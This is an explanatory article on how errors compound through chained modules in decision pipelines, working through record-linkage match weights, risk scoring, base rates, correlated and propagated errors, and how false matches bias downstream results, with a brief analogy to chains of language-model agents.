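# How Errors Compound Across Chained AI Components in a Decision Pipeline

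## What is a decision pipeline, and what counts as an error in one?

A decision pipeline is a computer system made of parts, called modules, in which each module's output becomes the next one's input and the last output is a decision or an action. Each module has its own error rate. Tax offices, banks, hospitals and makers of self-driving cars all run such systems. A mistake in an early module may pass to later ones, cause further mistakes or disappear without consequence. The way these mistakes combine in the final decision is usually called error compounding.

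An imaginary benefits agency, for example, wants to find people who are receiving payments they are not entitled to. It has its own claim records and a file of wages from the tax office. An identity resolution module decides which of these records refer to the same person. A risk scoring module then uses all the records filed under each person to estimate how likely the agency is to be overpaying them. If the score is high, a tracking module looks up the person's current address, and an officer goes there.

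### Deciding which records belong to one person

Identity resolution, which statisticians call record linkage, would be easy if every record carried an error-free number unique to one person. Binette and Steorts (2020) point out in *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* that often no such number exists, or privacy rules keep agencies from sharing it. Agencies must then compare names, birth dates and addresses, which clerks sometimes mistype and different people can share. According to *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research*, requiring every field to agree exactly rarely links records from different people but misses many true matches, because one typing error is enough to block a link.

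In 1969, Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter of Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics published a better method, which is still in everyday use. Kilss and Alvey (1985) reprinted their paper in full in *Record Linkage Techniques—1985*. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes a system that applies the method to people in the courts, prisons and probation service.

The method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The m probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. The u probability is the chance that it agrees when they belong to different people. *m and u values* (2023), an online tutorial, explains that m reflects the quality of the data and u reflects how common coincidences are. For sex, u is about 0.5, because two different people have the same sex about half the time.

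Asher, Resnick and colleagues (2020), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Record Linkage with a Focus on Linkage Processing*, calculate the match weight of a pair of records by adding up a weight for each field. A field that agrees contributes log₂(m/u), and a field that disagrees contributes log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is negative. Each extra point of match weight doubles the odds that the records belong together.

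Suppose a benefit claim and a wage record share the first name Jana, the birth date 14 March 1987 and the sex female, but have different postcodes. *Probabilistic linking to enhance deterministic algorithms and reduce linkage errors* (Hagger-Johnson, Harron and colleagues, 2017) gives values for birth date, sex and postcode in English hospital records. The values for first name are illustrative ones from the tutorial. Real systems would also compare surnames, which would add another row.

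| Field | m | u | Result | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 0.90 | 0.005 | agrees | +7.5 |
| Day of birth | 0.95 | 0.032 | agrees | +4.9 |
| Month of birth | 0.94 | 0.083 | agrees | +3.5 |
| Year of birth | 0.91 | 0.05 | agrees | +4.2 |
| Sex | 0.90 | 0.5 | agrees | +0.8 |
| Postcode | 0.68 | 0.00001 | differs | −1.6 |
| Total | | | | +19.3 |

A total of 19.3 means this pattern occurs roughly 630,000 times as often among true pairs as among pairs of strangers. The differing postcode subtracts little from the total because people move house, as the companion tutorial *partial match weights* (2023) explains. If the postcodes had agreed, the total would have been 37.0.

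Fellegi and Sunter then set two thresholds. The system links pairs above the upper one and leaves pairs below the lower one unlinked. A clerk examines the pairs in between, called "possible links". With thresholds at 10 and 30, Jana's two records go to the clerk. The paper's main theorem is that, for any chosen pair of error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs for the clerks. Clerks are expensive, and Fellegi and Sunter warned that a linkage process with many undecided pairs is "of doubtful utility".

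The theorem does not determine which error rates to accept, and Kamat and Gutman (2024), in *Analysis of Linked Files*, call the choice of thresholds subjective. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues tried thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 on their hospital data, checked the resulting links by hand, and chose a single threshold of 21.5, with no range of scores set aside for review. Jana's records would not be linked at that threshold.

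The two records would stay unlinked if the agency gave agreement on every first name the same weight. *Tutorial on the Fellegi-Sunter Model for Record Linkage*, Fellegi's slides for the 1985 workshop, gives the weight for agreement on a particular name as about log(1/p), where p is the share of people who have that name. Asher and colleagues cite a count of 51,210 Janas and 412,987 Janes among some 330 million Americans. On those figures, agreement on Jana is worth 12.7 points instead of 7.5, which raises the total above 24, and the system links the records. Two Janes with otherwise identical details would score 21.4 and fall just short of being linked.

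Adding the weights is valid only if the fields agree or disagree independently of one another among true matches, and likewise among non-matches. Often they don't. As Asher and colleagues observe, two strangers who are both called Mary almost certainly share a sex as well, so the 0.8 points for sex in the table mostly count the same coincidence twice. The distortion is small here, but relatives are a harder case because they may share a surname and an address, and twins share a birth date too. Hagger-Johnson and colleagues had to write special conditions for multiple births when they built their reference data. Fellegi and Sunter believed that the method would work despite such violations if the files held enough identifying detail. A 2019 comparison that Binette and Steorts describe supports them where the fields distinguish well between people, but modelling the dependence gave more accurate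 matches where the fields distinguished poorly.

To turn a match weight into a probability, the agency also needs to know how common true pairs are among all the pairs it compares. Two files that each list the same 100,000 people once form 10 billion pairs, of which 100,000 are true, or one in 100,000. Multiplying those odds by 630,000 gives about 6.3 to 1 in favour of a match, a probability of 86%. So about one in seven pairs that look like Jana's would be two different people. If each file lists a million people, the probability drops to 39%, even though the two records are unchanged, because more strangers could share Jana's details by chance.

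Agencies want to avoid making 10 billion comparisons, so most systems use blocking, which means they compare only records that already agree on some field, such as year of birth, and treat all other pairs as non-links. A wrong birth year then separates two records of the same person before the system computes a weight for the pair. Binette and Steorts describe entity resolution as four stages, in which a system puts the fields into a common format, blocks the records, links them, and merges each linked group into one representative record. The identity module is thus itself a small pipeline, in which errors can pass from one stage to the next.

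### Two kinds of linkage error, and two ways to count them

A false match is a link between records of different people. A missed match is a failure to link records of the same person. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false matches but increases missed ones.

Precision is the share of the module's links that are correct, and recall is the share of the true pairs that it finds. Howard Newcombe and colleagues, who built the first automatic computer linkage in 1959, joined birth records from British Columbia to marriage records. According to Binette and Steorts, Newcombe's team detected about 98.3% of the true matches, which is the recall, and about 0.7% of the team's links were false, which gives a precision of about 99.3%.

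Fellegi and Sunter's false-link rate is instead the share of all pairs of records from different people that are wrongly linked. Even a very low rate can produce many false links because there are so many such pairs. The two files of 100,000 people contain about 10 billion, so a rate of one in a million would produce about 10,000 false links. With at most 100,000 true links, precision could not exceed 91%.

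All these figures depend on someone knowing the correct answers, which is often doubtful for linkage. The Ministry of Justice has staff label samples of record pairs by hand, but it does not treat the labels as ground truth because even a person cannot be sure whether two records match.

### Scoring the risk

The scoring module turns a person's joined records into a risk score, which estimates how likely the person is to belong to the class of interest. For the imaginary agency, that class is the people it is overpaying. The module is typically a statistical model that analysts have fitted to past cases with known outcomes. The agency picks a threshold and flags everyone who scores above it.

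Precision and recall also apply to the flags. Precision is the share of flagged people whom the agency is actually overpaying, and recall is the share of overpaid people whom it flags. Lowering the threshold flags more overpaid people, but usually also more people who aren't overpaid. How many more depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the screened population that truly belongs to the class. Jana's link was so uncertain because the base rate of true pairs among all pairs of records is low.

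A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that about 30% of people who score 0.3 turn out to be overpaid. Calibration is useful, but it doesn't ensure that scores distinguish between people. A model that gives everyone the base rate as their score is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing whom to visit. A calibration check also applies only to the kind of data it used. If analysts checked calibration on records that each described one real person, the result may not carry over to records that mix two people.

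### Keeping track of where someone is

The word "tracking" refers to two different jobs. In video, a tracking system detects the people or vehicles in each frame and matches them to paths from earlier frames. It does this many times a second, and it typically errs by losing an object behind an obstacle or swapping the identities of two people who cross in front of the camera.

The agency's tracking module updates each person's location in a database using change-of-address forms and new tenancy records, which may arrive months or years apart. A correct address becomes wrong on the day the person moves, even though nobody has changed the record. The module's address should therefore count as correct only if the person lives there now, which is a stricter test than whether it matches the latest record.

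Both jobs also involve matching new sightings or forms to people already on file, so a false match can enter the pipeline at this late stage even if the identity module made none.

### A correct module with a false output

Now suppose the two Janas are different women. One draws an out-of-work benefit, and the other has a full-time job in another town. The identity module links their records, so the file now describes one Jana who claims to be unemployed while earning a salary.

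The scoring module gives this record a score of 0.9, which may be correct given what the record contains, since perhaps nine in ten people with such a file are overpaid. The tracking module returns the claimant's current address, and an officer visits her there. She has done nothing wrong, but an engineer who tested the scoring and tracking modules separately would find no fault in either.

Reliability engineers call an error that comes from a module itself a primary error, and one triggered by a faulty input a propagated error. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies these errors in self-driving cars, where a camera supplies images, a detection module finds objects in them, and a localization module works out where the objects are. The detection module makes a primary error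 if it misses a car in a clear image, and a propagated error if it misses the car because the image was too noisy. The miss can then lead the localization module to give a wrong position, which is also a propagated error. In the agency's pipeline, the false match is a primary error and the score of 0.9 is a propagated one.

Applying the distinction means asking whether the module would have been right if its input had been right. If it would have failed anyway, the error is its own, however bad the input was. Logs seldom contain the answer. Pan and colleagues stress that errors in later modules are not labelled by kind, and that a bad input makes a further error more likely but not certain. Some false matches do little or no damage. *Reflections on modern methods* (Doidge and Harron, 2019) gives the example of linking a dead person to another dead person's death record, which leaves the fact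 of death correct, though the date may be wrong.

An error rate can refer to how often a single module makes mistakes on correct input, or to the end-to-end error rate, which is how often the pipeline's final decision doesn't match the truth. The end-to-end rate is the one that matters to the person affected by the decision. It depends on how the module rates combine, and it can be high even when every module's own rate is low.

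Chains of language-model agents have the same structure. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools such as a search engine. One agent might collect documents about a company, another summarize them, and a third recommend whether to lend it money. If the first agent retrieves the accounts of a different firm with the same name, the summary can be faithful and the recommendation well argued, but both will concern the wrong company. These agents usually pass on free text instead of fixed fields, so there is no short list of m and u values for predicting the errors. But free text may include details, such as a head office in the wrong country, that give a later agent a chance to catch the mistake.

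## How do the error rates of separate modules combine?

The simplest method is to multiply the modules' accuracy rates. If the agency's identity module is right 95% of the time, and its scoring and tracking modules are each right 90% of the time, the whole pipeline should be right 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 77% of the time. Reliability engineers call this product rule Lusser's law, after Robert Lusser, one of the field's pioneers. A military handbook hosted by the US Navy's ship systems command, NAVSEA, traces the rule to the German V-1 missile team of the Second World War. Eric Pieruschka, one of the team's theorists, argued that if one part survives with probability p, then n identical parts all survive with probability pⁿ.

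Long chains often fail under this rule. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives the example of a ten-step task in which each step succeeds 95% of the time, but the whole task succeeds only about 60% of the time. With twenty steps, it succeeds 36% of the time.

The rule assumes that parts fail independently and that the first failure brings down the system. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a page from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, sets out both assumptions for systems of parts in series. They are reasonable for many machines but doubtful for a decision pipeline, where the same messy file can cause errors in every module and a later module sometimes corrects an earlier mistake.

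### What holds without independence

Suppose the agency knows the three accuracies but not how the errors are related. Out of 1,000 cases, the identity module gets 50 wrong, the scoring module 100 and the tracking module 100. If no two errors fall on the same case, they affect 250 cases and the pipeline is right 75% of the time. If the errors overlap as much as possible, they all fall on the same 100 cases and the pipeline is right 90% of the time. The pipeline's actual accuracy must be within this range.

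*Odds Law* (2026) proves general bounds on the chance that every module in a chain is right. That chance is at least one minus the sum of the modules' error rates, and at most the accuracy of the least accurate module.

The product, 77%, is close to the bottom of the range from 75% to 90%, so independence is nearly the worst case for a short chain of fairly accurate modules. Another pattern of errors could lower the figure by at most two percentage points but could raise it by as much as thirteen. The range is much wider for long chains. For twenty steps at 95% each, it runs from 0% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use.

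The agency does not need to assume independence if it measures each module's accuracy on the cases that every earlier module got right. The chance that all three modules are right equals the chance that the identity module is right, times the chance that the scoring module is right when the identity module was, times the chance that the tracking module is right when both of the others were. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, however the errors are related. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, uses the same step to show that multiplication gives a valid guarantee if each stage's error limit holds among the cases that every earlier stage got right.

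Most test reports instead give each module's average accuracy over whatever inputs it received, and multiplying these averages only approximates the accuracy of the whole chain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same problem affects the confidence figures that some AI systems attach to their outputs. If an agent reports 90% confidence at each of two steps, and is right 90% of the time at each, the chance that it gets both right could still be anything from 80% to 90%.

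### Letting later modules recover

The product rule also treats every error as permanent. To drop that assumption, let a be the chance that a module gives a right output from a right input, and b the chance that it gives a right output from a wrong one. If r_(k−1) is the chance that the output of step k − 1 is right, then

r_k = r_(k−1) · a + (1 − r_(k−1)) · b.

The first term covers cases that were right and stay right, and the second covers cases that were wrong and become right. With b = 0 the formula reduces to the product rule. With a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, starting from correct data, the two give very different pictures:

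| Steps | Every step right (product rule) | Final output right (with recovery) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 90% | 92% |
| 5 | 77% | 87% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% |
| 20 | 36% | 86% |

Accuracy stops falling once each step repairs as many cases as it spoils. Setting r_k equal to r_(k−1) in the formula gives that level as b/(1 − a + b), which here is 0.3/0.35, or about 0.86. The gap between accuracy and that level is multiplied by a − b = 0.65 at every step, so accuracy nearly reaches it after ten steps. Even a small chance of recovery matters in a long chain. With b = 0.05, accuracy would level off at 0.5 instead of falling toward zero.

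Both columns of the table describe the same chain. After twenty steps, only 36% of cases have had no errors, but 86% have a correct final output, because many of the others went wrong at some step and were correct again by the end. The 86% usually matters most to the person affected by the decision, while an auditor who wants every entry in the file to be correct would care about the 36%.

Suppose an analyst measures the accuracy of each of the twenty modules inside the running chain, gets 95%, 92%, 90% and so on down to 86%, and multiplies them to get about 6%. This third figure is wrong. The measured accuracies already include the effects of errors from earlier modules, so multiplying them counts those errors repeatedly.

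Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the same formula on eight language models that answered eight sets of questions and then reconsidered their answers several times. They estimated a and b from a single round of reconsideration and used them to predict the accuracy of five rounds. The predictions closely matched the results. When they raised or lowered the accuracy of the initial answers, the models still reached the same final accuracy, as the formula implies.

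This is good evidence for the formula, but errors are easier to correct in this setting than in most pipelines, because a model that reconsiders its answer still has the original question. The agency's scoring module has only the joined file, which contains no sign that it mixes up the two Janas. The module's b could therefore be close to zero, except when a stranger's records happen to lead to the right decision. Modules also differ, so a real pipeline needs a separate a and b for each one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) lists as an open question when chains of language-model agents amplify errors and when they dampen them.

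An agency might try to raise b by adding a checker after each module. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* describes such a checker with four rates, which combine into two: the share of wrong outputs it fixes and the share of right outputs it spoils. A checker that catches 60% of errors and repairs half of those fixes 30% of wrong outputs. If it also questions 5% of right outputs and damages a fifth of those, it spoils 1% of right outputs. Adding this checker after every step of a ten-step chain whose steps are 95% accurate raises the chain's success rate from 60% to 63%. If the checker questions 20% of right outputs instead, it spoils 4% of them, and the chain's success rate drops to 47%.

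A module with 95% accuracy produces nineteen right outputs for every wrong one. To do more good than harm, a checker has to fix wrong outputs at more than nineteen times the rate at which it spoils right ones. This condition gets harder to meet as the module becomes more accurate.

### The agency's pipeline in numbers

So far we have counted all errors alike, as a single accuracy figure does. But it matters greatly to the people affected whether the agency overlooks someone it is overpaying or sends an officer to someone it isn't overpaying.

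Suppose the agency screens 1,000,000 people and is overpaying 1,000 of them. Each of the 1,000 has one incriminating record, such as an undeclared wage. The identity module files 95% of these records under the right person, 2% under a wrong person and 3% under nobody. The scoring module flags 90% of the people whose file contains such a record, whether or not the record is theirs, and 1% of everyone else. For simplicity, assume that everyone who receives a stranger's record is correctly paid.

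| Group | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid, own record on file | 950 | 855 |
| Overpaid, record missing from file | 50 | 0.5 |
| Correctly paid, stranger's record on file | 20 | 18 |
| Correctly paid, no such record on file | 998,980 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 10,860 |

The tracking module then supplies an address, which is right for 90% of the people flagged. The officers find about 770 of the 1,000 overpaid people at home, or 77%, as the product rule predicts. But they make about 10,860 visits, so only about 7% of visits reach an overpaid person at the right address.

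The product rule correctly gives how many of the true cases make it through the pipeline here. It doesn't account for the 999,000 people who aren't true cases, who receive almost all of the wrong visits. Overall accuracy doesn't help either. The agency correctly decides whether to flag someone for about 99% of the people it screens, but flagging nobody would raise that figure to 99.9%.

The trouble is the base rate. One percent sounds like a small rate of false flags, but it applies to nearly a million people, while the 90% applies to fewer than a thousand. If the modules stay exactly the same and only the number of overpaid people changes, the results are as follows:

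| Base rate | True flags | False flags | Visits that reach an overpaid person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 86 | 10,001 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 856 | 10,008 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 8,555 | 10,078 | 41% |
| 1 in 10 | 85,550 | 10,780 | 80% |

The number of true flags changes with the population tested, while the number of false flags hardly changes. A vendor who tested this pipeline on a sample in which one person in ten was overpaid could honestly report that 80% of visits would succeed, but an agency that used it on the general population of claimants could find that 7% did.

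The arithmetic is the same as for Jana's match weight. An overpaid person is about 85 times as likely to be flagged as a correctly paid one, so a flag multiplies the odds of overpayment by about 85. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 12.

False matches account for 18 of the 10,008 false flags in the original example, or about 0.2%. That small share doesn't by itself establish that identity errors matter little or that the agency should spend its money on the scoring module.

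Suppose the new scoring module flags only 1 in 100,000 of the people with no incriminating record, while still flagging 90% of those who have one. Such a module works more like a rule that acts on one decisive piece of evidence and ignores almost everything else than like a typical statistical model. False flags among people with no incriminating record fall from 9,990 to 10, but the 18 people flagged because of a stranger's record are still flagged. False matches now cause 18 of the 28 false flags, or about 64%.

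This is a large improvement for the population as a whole, and about 87% of visits now reach an overpaid person at the right address. The identity module now causes most of the wrongful flags, and further work on how the scoring module treats ordinary files won't help the people it affects. The tracking module has become the largest source of wasted visits, since it sends officers to the wrong address for about 86 of the 855 overpaid people flagged. Neither module has changed, but a module's share of the errors depends on how well the others work, so an estimate of that share goes out of date whenever the agency improves any of them.

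### When errors fall on the same cases

All these figures are calculated as if people differed only in whether they are overpaid. In practice, some people's files are harder to process than others. Someone who moves house often is harder both to link and to find, while a person with a rare name and one stable address may be easy for both modules.

Suppose half of all cases are easy, with a 99% chance of success at each step, and half are hard, with an 89% chance. Over ten steps, the easy cases succeed 90% of the time and the hard ones 31% of the time, so about 61% of all cases succeed. Raising the average per-step rate of 94% to the tenth power gives only 54%.

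The average underestimates the chain's reliability because errors are concentrated in the hard cases. A case that has already failed can't fail the chain again, so further errors on it don't add to the total number of failures. The hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far, shows the same effect. It falls from 6% at the first step to 3.6% at the eleventh because about three quarters of the surviving cases are easy by then, even though no module has improved.

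The 61% figure is better for the agency than for people with difficult files, who are about a third as likely as everyone else to get a correct result. Neither the average accuracy nor the end-to-end rate shows this difference.

Li measured the correlation between the errors of two stages in a system for detecting network intrusions, in which a language model first classifies traffic and then identifies the attack variant. The correlation averaged 0.30 across six models and two datasets, though it was close to zero on some tasks. After comparing pairs of stages that used the same model with pairs that used different models, Li concluded that the errors were correlated because some inputs were hard for both stages, not because both stages shared one model's weakness.

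A correlation of 0.30 between the errors of two stages has a fairly modest effect on the chain. If each stage fails on 5% of inputs, both fail on 0.25% of inputs when their errors are independent and on about 1.7% when they are correlated. The share of inputs on which at least one stage fails drops from 9.75% to about 8.3%.

Engineers usually worry about correlated failures because they weaken backups. If two clerks check the same file and each misses 10% of errors, together they miss only 1% if their misses are independent, but 10% if they always overlook the same things. A backup system fails only if all its parts fail, whereas a chain fails if any part fails. Shared failures therefore hurt a backup system but help a chain, because they leave more cases untouched. Li proves both results. A pipeline with a checker contains both structures, so correlation can help in one place and hurt in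 another.

### Testing the claim that correlation makes chains worse

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about chains. They tested ten language models on 396 tasks of different lengths. In an appendix, they argue that positively correlated errors make success on long tasks much less likely than the product rule predicts. This argument sounds plausible and leads to practical advice, so it is worth checking.

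They assume that each of T steps fails with probability ε and that failures at any two steps have a positive covariance, ρε². They correctly calculate that the number of failed steps varies more from run to run than it would if failures were independent. From this they conclude that the chance of no failure is at most exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2), a bound that decreases as ρ grows.

Two steps are enough to test it. The chance that at least one is wrong is ε + ε minus the chance that both are wrong, because adding the two chances counts the overlap twice. Therefore

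P(both right) = 1 − 2ε + P(both wrong).

With each step's error rate ε fixed, positive correlation makes both steps wrong together more often, so the chance that both are right also rises. If ε is 0.1, independent steps are both wrong 1% of the time and both right 81% of the time. If correlation raises the chance that both are wrong to 6%, the chance that both are right rises to 86%. The appendix's formula gives at most 78%.

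The gap is much larger in longer chains. If ten steps each fail 10% of the time, but always in the same runs, the whole chain succeeds 90% of the time, while the formula gives a maximum success rate of 0.6%.

The mistake is inferring that more variation in the number of errors per run means fewer successful runs. Consider 1,000 runs of ten steps with 1,000 errors in total, an average of one per run. If every run has exactly one error, there is no variation and no run succeeds. If the errors are independent, about 349 runs have none and succeed. If all the errors occur in the same 100 runs, variation is at its greatest and 900 runs succeed.

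Khanal and colleagues make a stronger claim in their discussion, that with correlated errors the chance of failure grows at least in proportion to ε · e^(ρT). This can't be right for long chains, because the chance of failure never exceeds εT, however the errors depend on each other, and the exponential eventually grows larger than εT. They also recommend that developers prioritize reducing the correlation over reducing the error rate. But in the two-step case, reducing the correlation without changing the error rate would make success less likely.

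With three or more steps, positive correlation between pairs doesn't guarantee a better result than the product rule predicts, although this doesn't fix the derivation. Suppose each of three steps fails in 100 of 1,000 cases, and any two fail together in 11, slightly more than the 10 expected under independence. If those 11 cases are the same for every pair, all three steps are right in 722 cases, slightly fewer than the 729 the product rule predicts. If the three steps never all fail together, they are all right in 733. Li proves more generally that information about pairs isn't enough to determine the risk of a longer chain.

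A stricter condition, called association, does guarantee it. In *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966) call parts associated if any two performance measures that never get worse when a part improves have non-negative covariance. They prove that the probability that associated parts all work is at least the product of their separate reliabilities. For two parts, non-negative covariance between them is enough. Huseby and Dahl derive the same result for the lifetime of a system in series in *STK3405*, a reliability course at the University of Oslo. Cases that are easy or hard for every step, as in the example above, satisfy the condition.

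Khanal and colleagues observed some models failing faster on longer tasks than multiplication predicts. That finding doesn't depend on the appendix, but it needs another explanation, such as steps getting harder as a task goes on.

### When one error causes the next

Part of the confusion arises because people also call propagated errors "correlated". Whether propagation lowers a chain's success rate depends on what one holds fixed.

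If two modules each fail on 10% of correct inputs, and the second fails on 50% of wrong ones, both are right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The second module's failure rate on wrong inputs doesn't affect this figure, because the first module has already made a mistake in those cases. Propagation does raise the second module's overall error rate to 14%, so the final output is right 86% of the time, instead of the 90% it would be if the second module handled wrong inputs as well as correct ones.

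An analyst who tested the modules separately on correct inputs would multiply 0.9 by 0.9 and get 81%, the correct probability of an error-free run. One who measured them in the running pipeline would multiply 0.9 by 0.86 and get 77%, which is too low. An analyst who took the second module's 10% error rate from a laboratory test and assumed it applied to the final output would be too optimistic. This last mistake fits Pan and colleagues' warning that ignoring propagation can lead engineers to underestimate the risk of system failure.

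*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) measures error rates for language models tracking a changing state over many steps of reasoning. The models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct step and in 8.9% of steps that followed an error, so an error nearly tripled the risk of another in the next step. If those rates held throughout, ten steps would all be correct about 73% of the time, because the 3.1% rate applies until the first error. Using the long-run average error rate of about 3.3% for every step gives a slightly lower figure, 72%. The higher rate after an error affects only runs that have already gone wrong, which end up with more errors and are less likely to return to a correct answer.

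Sometimes the design of a pipeline makes propagation certain. Li describes a common arrangement in which the first stage picks a broad category of attack and the second can choose only among the variants within that category. If the category is wrong, the right variant isn't on the list, and the second stage fails no matter how good it is. In this arrangement, the errors of the two stages had a correlation close to 1. When Li let the second stage identify the variant independently, the average correlation fell to the 0.30 reported above. The restricted list of answers caused the near-perfect correlation, but an engineer who saw only that figure might suspect that both stages found the same inputs difficult and try to train a better second model.

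## What does a wrong identity match do to the steps after it?

A false match gave one of the two Janas a stranger's wages, and the scoring module then flagged her for work she had never done. Doidge and Harron explain that a linkage error can leave a gap in someone's data, put a wrong value there, or wrongly include them in an analysis or exclude them from it. It can also change how many people the data seem to contain, by merging two people into one or splitting one person into two.

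### Three questions about a link

The effect of a wrong match on later steps depends largely on what the link is used for. Doidge and Harron suggest asking whether the existence of a link is itself informative, whether it determines whom the analyst includes, and whether linking can merge different people's records or split one person's.

When only some people should have a record, whether a link exists is itself information. Researchers who link patients to a register of deaths treat a link as proof that the patient died, so a missed match makes a dead patient look alive and a false match makes a living patient look dead. The agency's search for undeclared wages works the same way, because a claimant whose wage record was missed looks exactly like one who doesn't work. If every claimant should have a record, as in a file of rents, the agency can at least see that a record is missing.

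Links can also determine who gets screened. If the agency removes everyone linked to the register of deaths before it calculates scores, a false match would drop a living claimant from the screening. Doidge and Harron give the example of a study of long flights and blood clots, in which researchers joined flight records to hospital records and analysed only the passengers who appeared in both. A missed match would remove a passenger who did go to hospital from that study. At the agency, a missed match could leave a claimant's rent figure blank, which would exclude the claimant if the scoring model needs that figure and the agency skips anyone without it.

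When a file lists events instead of people, a wrong match can merge two people into one or split one person into two. Two hospital admissions might belong to one patient or two, and the only way to find out is to link the records. The agency's file lists claims, so it has the same problem. If two women called Jana each claim housing benefit and the identity module merges them, the file shows one woman claiming twice.

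The table applies these questions to five links that the agency might make.

| Claims linked to | Purpose | Missed match | False match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages reported by employers | Find people who work | Overpaid person overlooked | Honest person suspected |
| Wages declared by claimants | Clear people who reported their work | Honest person suspected | Overpaid person cleared |
| Register of deaths | Remove the dead | Dead person stays on the list | Living person removed |
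| File of rents | Supply a figure for the score | Blank | Wrong figure |
| Other claims | Gather each person's claims | One person split in two | Two people merged |

A missed match in the first row lets an overpaid person go undetected, but in the second row it makes an honest person look as if she had hidden her wages. The agency therefore can't assume that one kind of linkage error is always safe and use the same threshold for every file.

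Some missed matches do no harm because another record contains the same information. In Doidge and Harron's example, a patient who returns to hospital twice still counts as readmitted if the system misses one of the returns. An overpaid claimant with twelve monthly wage records can still be found unless the identity module misses all twelve. False matches don't have this protection, because one wage record from a stranger is enough to make an honest claimant look employed. If the chance of that is 0.2% each month and the months are independent, it reaches 2.4% over a year. In practice the module would probably repeat the same mistake every month, because the names and dates stay the same. Fewer people would then be affected, but each would have a longer false work history.

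A wrong link often causes errors in two people's cases. Harron, Doidge and Goldstein (2020) note in *Assessing data linkage quality in cohort studies* that when a record is linked to the wrong person, the link to the right person is also missed. This happened to 20 of the 1,000 incriminating records in the earlier calculation. Each one put a correctly paid person under suspicion and removed the evidence against an overpaid one.

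### Correct totals can hide wrong individuals

When a link determines a person's status, as a link to a death record does, missed matches lower the total and false matches raise it. Suppose 500 of the agency's claimants died last year. The identity module misses 25 of them and links 25 living claimants to other people's death records. It reports 475 + 25 = 500 deaths. The total is correct, so comparing it with official statistics would not reveal that 50 people have the wrong status. If the agency acts on the result, 25 dead people continue to receive payments and 25 living people lose theirs.

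Harron and colleagues describe a case in which the error rates were known. Moore and colleagues had linked a cohort of prisoners to a death register to compare death rates between prisoners who had and hadn't been in hospital for psychiatric care. The linkage found 275 (88%) of the 311 prisoners known to have died in prison. It also wrongly assigned a death record to 23 (0.3%) of the 7,558 known to be still alive in prison at the end of the study.

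At these rates, the two kinds of error cancel out in the death count if about 2.6% of a cohort dies. In a cohort of 10,000 people with 256 deaths, the linkage would miss about 30 deaths and wrongly count about 30 living people as dead. It would undercount deaths in a cohort with a higher death rate and overcount them in a cohort with a lower one.

The errors don't cancel out in a comparison between groups. Suppose one group is truly twice as likely to die as another, and both have the error rates that Moore and colleagues measured:

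| True death rates | Death rates after linkage | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 9.1% and 4.7% | 1.94 |
| 2% and 1% | 2.1% and 1.2% | 1.74 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 0.48% and 0.39% | 1.22 |

Missed matches alone would leave the ratio at 2, because they remove the same share of deaths from both groups. False matches add almost the same number of deaths per thousand people to each group and so make the groups look more alike. When deaths are rare, false deaths outnumber real ones and most of the difference disappears. Moore and colleagues also found that linkage error biased their relative risk towards no difference, even though they assumed the same error rates for both groups.

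A wrong identity match may do little harm if the next step needs only a total. *Theoretical Limits of Record Linkage and Microclustering* (2017) shows that accurate entity resolution can be effectively impossible, even under ideal conditions, if different people's records are too similar. Yet in one of its simulations, inspired by human rights work, estimates of the number of people were sometimes accurate even though the individual matches weren't. Such an estimate could help someone counting the victims of a war, but an officer who has to visit a particular person needs the individual match to be right.

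### How false matches flatten a relationship

False matches also weaken the relationships that a scoring module learns from. John Neter, Scott Maynes and K. Ramanathan described this effect in 1965, and *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage* (2020) credits them with noticing it first.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how overpayments rise with undeclared wages. The claims file contains each person's overpayment, Y, from past investigations, and the tax office's file contains the wage, X. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the wage:

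β = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X).

Let X* be the wage that appears in the linked file. A share λ of the links is right, and for those people X* is their own wage. For everyone else it is the wage of a random stranger, which has no relationship to their overpayment, so its covariance with Y is zero. Therefore

Cov(X*, Y) = λ · Cov(X, Y) + (1 − λ) · 0.

Wrong links attach the wages of randomly chosen people, which vary as much as the correct wages, so Var(X*) equals Var(X). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives a slope of λβ. If 90% of the links are right, the analyst finds 90% of the true slope. More data makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove this bias.

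Suppose overpayments rise by 40 cents for every euro of wages, the average wage is 500 euros, and the average overpayment is 200 euros. A claimant who really earns 1,500 euros is then overpaid by 600 euros on average. If 90% of links are right, the slope falls from 0.40 to 0.36, and the risk model predicts an overpayment of 560 euros for this claimant. For a claimant with no wages, it predicts 20 euros instead of zero.

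The model would still pass a calibration check on the linked file. Of every ten people whose file shows a wage of 1,500 euros, nine earned that wage and are overpaid by 600 euros on average. The tenth has a stranger's wage on file and is overpaid by 200 on average. The model predicts 560 for all ten, which matches their overall average but is 40 too low for the nine and 360 too high for the tenth.

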